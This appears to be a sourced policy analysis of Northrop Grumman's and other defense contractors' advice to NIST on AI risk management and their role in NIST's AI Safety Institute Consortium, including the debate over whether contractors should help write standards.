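Northrop Grumman's letter of interest to NIST is not public, so any match between its work and the expertise NIST requested in 2023 is an inference. Its work fits some of the requested areas better than others.

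| Expertise NIST requested | Related work Northrop Grumman has described | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| TEVV | Testing AI for accuracy and automating the records | Close, though the company describes its methods only in general terms |
| AI governance | A board for high-risk uses and reviews within business sectors | Close |
| Human-AI teaming | Keeping people involved in highly automated systems | Close |
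| Workforce skills | Annual AI training for about 95,000 employees | Partial, because the account does not describe the training's content |
| Red-teaming | Cyber products for military and intelligence customers | Indirect, because attacking an AI model takes some different skills from attacking a network |

### Advice to NIST in 2022

Northrop Grumman's best-documented contribution to NIST's work on AI is a set of comments it sent before the consortium existed. Northrop Grumman (2022) submitted them on April 28, after its Responsible AI Working Group reviewed the first draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) also includes comments from Booz Allen Hamilton, but none from Lockheed Martin.

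Two of the company's comments concerned how NIST's draft defined accuracy and reliability. The draft defined accuracy as how correctly a model captures a relationship in its training data. The company objected that this assumes the data represent reality fairly. A model trained on photographs of fishing boats mislabeled as patrol boats, for example, could learn the mistake perfectly and still count as accurate under the draft's definition. The draft defined reliability as consistently producing the same results, and the company asked NIST to allow for AI systems whose results vary.

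The draft also made the absence of harmful bias a condition of fairness, and the company wanted to replace "absence" with "mitigation". It argued that historical data may contain harmful bias, but that throwing the data out could be counterproductive. It said developers should instead find the source of the bias and reduce its effects in the finished product.

In a second letter on September 23, Muller (2022), the company's chief of responsible technology, wrote that NIST had addressed its earlier comments, particularly on AI's potential benefits and the importance of context. The company's own statement is the only evidence that its advice had an effect. The April letter did not ask for more about benefits, so Muller may also have been referring to earlier exchanges.

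Muller's main request was about human-AI teaming. The new draft described the human only as a decision-maker who receives suggestions from an AI system, and Muller wanted NIST to rewrite the passage to reflect a National Academies study in which people and AI work as a team. The company's *AI Ethics* page gives an example of what a person can add. When a puddle's depth is unknown, a person can judge from the surroundings that it might not be safe to drive through.

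NIST included human-AI teaming in its 2023 request for consortium members. The letter may have influenced that decision, but the National Academies had already drawn attention to the subject.

### The direct evidence of participation

The only direct evidence found of Northrop Grumman taking part in the consortium is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s AI Roundtable Following Launch of First-Ever Consortium*. Northrop Grumman was the only weapons maker among the nine members the department named as attending, who also included Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and the University of Maryland. The attendees discussed evaluating AI models, education about good safety practices, and making different countries' approaches work together.

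Elham Tabassi, the NIST official to whom Northrop Grumman had addressed both its 2022 letters, spoke at the event as the AI Safety Institute's chief technology officer. The department reported that the attendees were eager to take part in its work, but did not name the company's representative or say what that person contributed to the discussion. The company's inclusion in a group of nine suggests that the department valued having a defense company there, but it is not evidence that the company did technical work afterwards.

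Web searches turn up no named Northrop Grumman representative, no working group assignment and no NIST publication that acknowledges the company for consortium work. Neither the AI section of the 2026 proxy statement nor the business section of the 10-K mentions the consortium. Evidence of the company's participation might still appear in its sustainability reports or in the programs of consortium events.

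No source found connects Muller with the consortium, though she would have been an obvious person for Northrop Grumman to send. According to GovConWire's *Amanda Muller Promoted to Northrop Chief of Responsible Technology*, she joined the company as a systems engineer in 2006, and her new job was to shape its processes, tools and policies for governing AI.

Northrop Grumman is also missing from NIST's list of public comments on the agency's tasks under Biden's executive order. Most of the comments arrived in early February 2024. Credo AI, the startup that supplied Northrop Grumman's governance software, did comment. Consortium members did not have to send public comments, and Northrop Grumman may have preferred to give its views inside the consortium, where the confidentiality clause protected unpublished results.

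### Lockheed Martin and the other contractors

Lockheed Martin has expertise in running AI on closed military networks. In October 2025, the company announced that it would add Google's Gemini models to its "AI Factory", its system for developing and using AI (Lockheed Martin, 2025). The models would run on its own premises in "air-gapped" environments, which have no connection to outside networks. This experience could help a group studying secure deployment, but the announcement concerned tools for Lockheed Martin's staff and was not an offer to the consortium.

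In March 2026, Lockheed Martin also answered NIST's public request for comments on securing AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a roundup for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington research group, lists the company as addressing all five of NIST's main topics. It associates the company with calls for a public database of AI vulnerabilities, similar to the existing one for ordinary software, and for additions to MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of ways to attack AI systems.

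Lockheed Martin sent this advice through a process open to anyone, so it does not count as a contribution to the consortium. Northrop Grumman is not in the roundup, but Wallsten and Oh Lam included only selected comments, so the company may have sent one that they left out. On the available evidence, Northrop Grumman was advising NIST on AI by 2022 and Lockheed Martin by 2026.

Three other contractors said more about their plans, and Booz Allen was the most specific. In an undated statement, evidently from around the consortium's launch, it said it would at first support the groups on capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. It offered research and expertise in national security, generative AI and adversarial machine learning (the study of how to fool or corrupt AI models). NIST had the final say on groups, so even this was only a plan. Booz Allen was no longer on the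 member list by October 2026, and its statement doesn't show what work it had done by then.

General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT) said it would use its Luna AI Digital Accelerator to assess language models, analyze training data and identify risks to the accuracy of a model's output, according to an Intelligence Community News account that matches the opening of GDIT's own release. GDIT also cited its past work on detecting healthcare fraud and analyzing aviation safety data, which is evidence of expertise. Neither account reports a result from the promised use of Luna.

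GE Aerospace offered its experience of governing AI internally. According to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, Paul Ardis, who managed AI and computer vision technologies at the company's research center, would lead its participation. Roberts's *GE Aerospace Added to NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium* quotes a statement in which Ardis looked forward to sharing what the company's AI Board had learned and to learning from other members. GE Aerospace uses AI to monitor engines and inspect parts. It sent NIST comments on the executive order on January 31, 2024, before it joined the consortium. The trade reports do not establish what Ardis or the AI Board later gave the consortium.

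The original agreement allowed these contractors to describe their plans, so Northrop Grumman's silence in 2024 was probably its own choice. It may have seen little commercial value in a public statement.

### The arguments about contractors in standards work

The case for including defense companies rests on their experience with systems that have to work under difficult conditions. When GDIT joined, its chief technology officer, Ben Gianni, cited the company's more than two decades of using AI in government work. Craig Lawrence, then interim head of ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that supports the defense and intelligence agencies, likewise cited the laboratory's contributions to AI engineering and assurance, which means building justified confidence that a system will work as intended. He said the consortium would let ARLIS help coordinate methods across the federal government.

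The argument is plausible, though both men were promoting their own organizations. People who have tested aircraft or satellites know how to write a requirement, look for the conditions in which a system fails and keep records that others can check. Their experience should transfer best to AI with a limited job, such as landing an aircraft. It is less useful for a general chatbot, because users can ask almost anything and no engineer can list every correct answer.

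The opposing worry is that companies will help write standards that favor their own products. Wallsten and Oh Lam discuss this risk for AI companies in general, without singling out defense contractors. They argue that a standard built around one technical design helps the company that already sells it and forces everyone else to adapt. They add that voluntary standards often become compulsory in practice once courts treat them as a measure of reasonable care, insurers use them to set terms, or federal agencies write them into contracts.

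Northrop Grumman made 84% of its 2025 sales to the US government, and it told investors in its 10-K that new AI regulations could raise its costs or slow its deliveries. Like its competitors, it therefore has a financial interest in standards it can meet cheaply. GDIT's plan to use Luna gives GDIT a more direct interest, because it would benefit if NIST's methods for assessing language models came to resemble those in its own product. There is no evidence that this happened.

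Wallsten and Oh Lam do not think companies currently dominate the process. Comments on AI agents came from model developers, cloud companies, security firms and many others, and no part of the market was concentrated enough for a single firm to set the rules. The consortium's membership is similarly broad. Their argument is less reassuring for a specialized subject such as testing autonomous military aircraft, where a few large contractors have most of the experience and the five biggest are all now members.

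In an April 2022 letter, Northrop Grumman made a reasonable request that also suited the company. NIST's draft said that all stakeholder groups, including people the technology might affect, should ideally have a part in managing an AI system's risks. The company asked NIST to change this to "all affected stakeholder groups", explaining that most of its AI systems would never interact with the general public, so the public would not be a stakeholder in them.

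The change would spare a company from consulting the public about, for example, software that schedules radar maintenance. But a system can affect people who never interact with it, such as those living under an uncrewed aircraft's flight path, who could be hurt if it crashes. The company's proposed wording could include these people, but its explanation would leave them out.

NIST published the letter, so anyone can compare the request with the framework and judge whether the agency conceded too much. Outsiders could not check a suggestion made in a consortium working group the same way unless NIST or the members later published the drafts.
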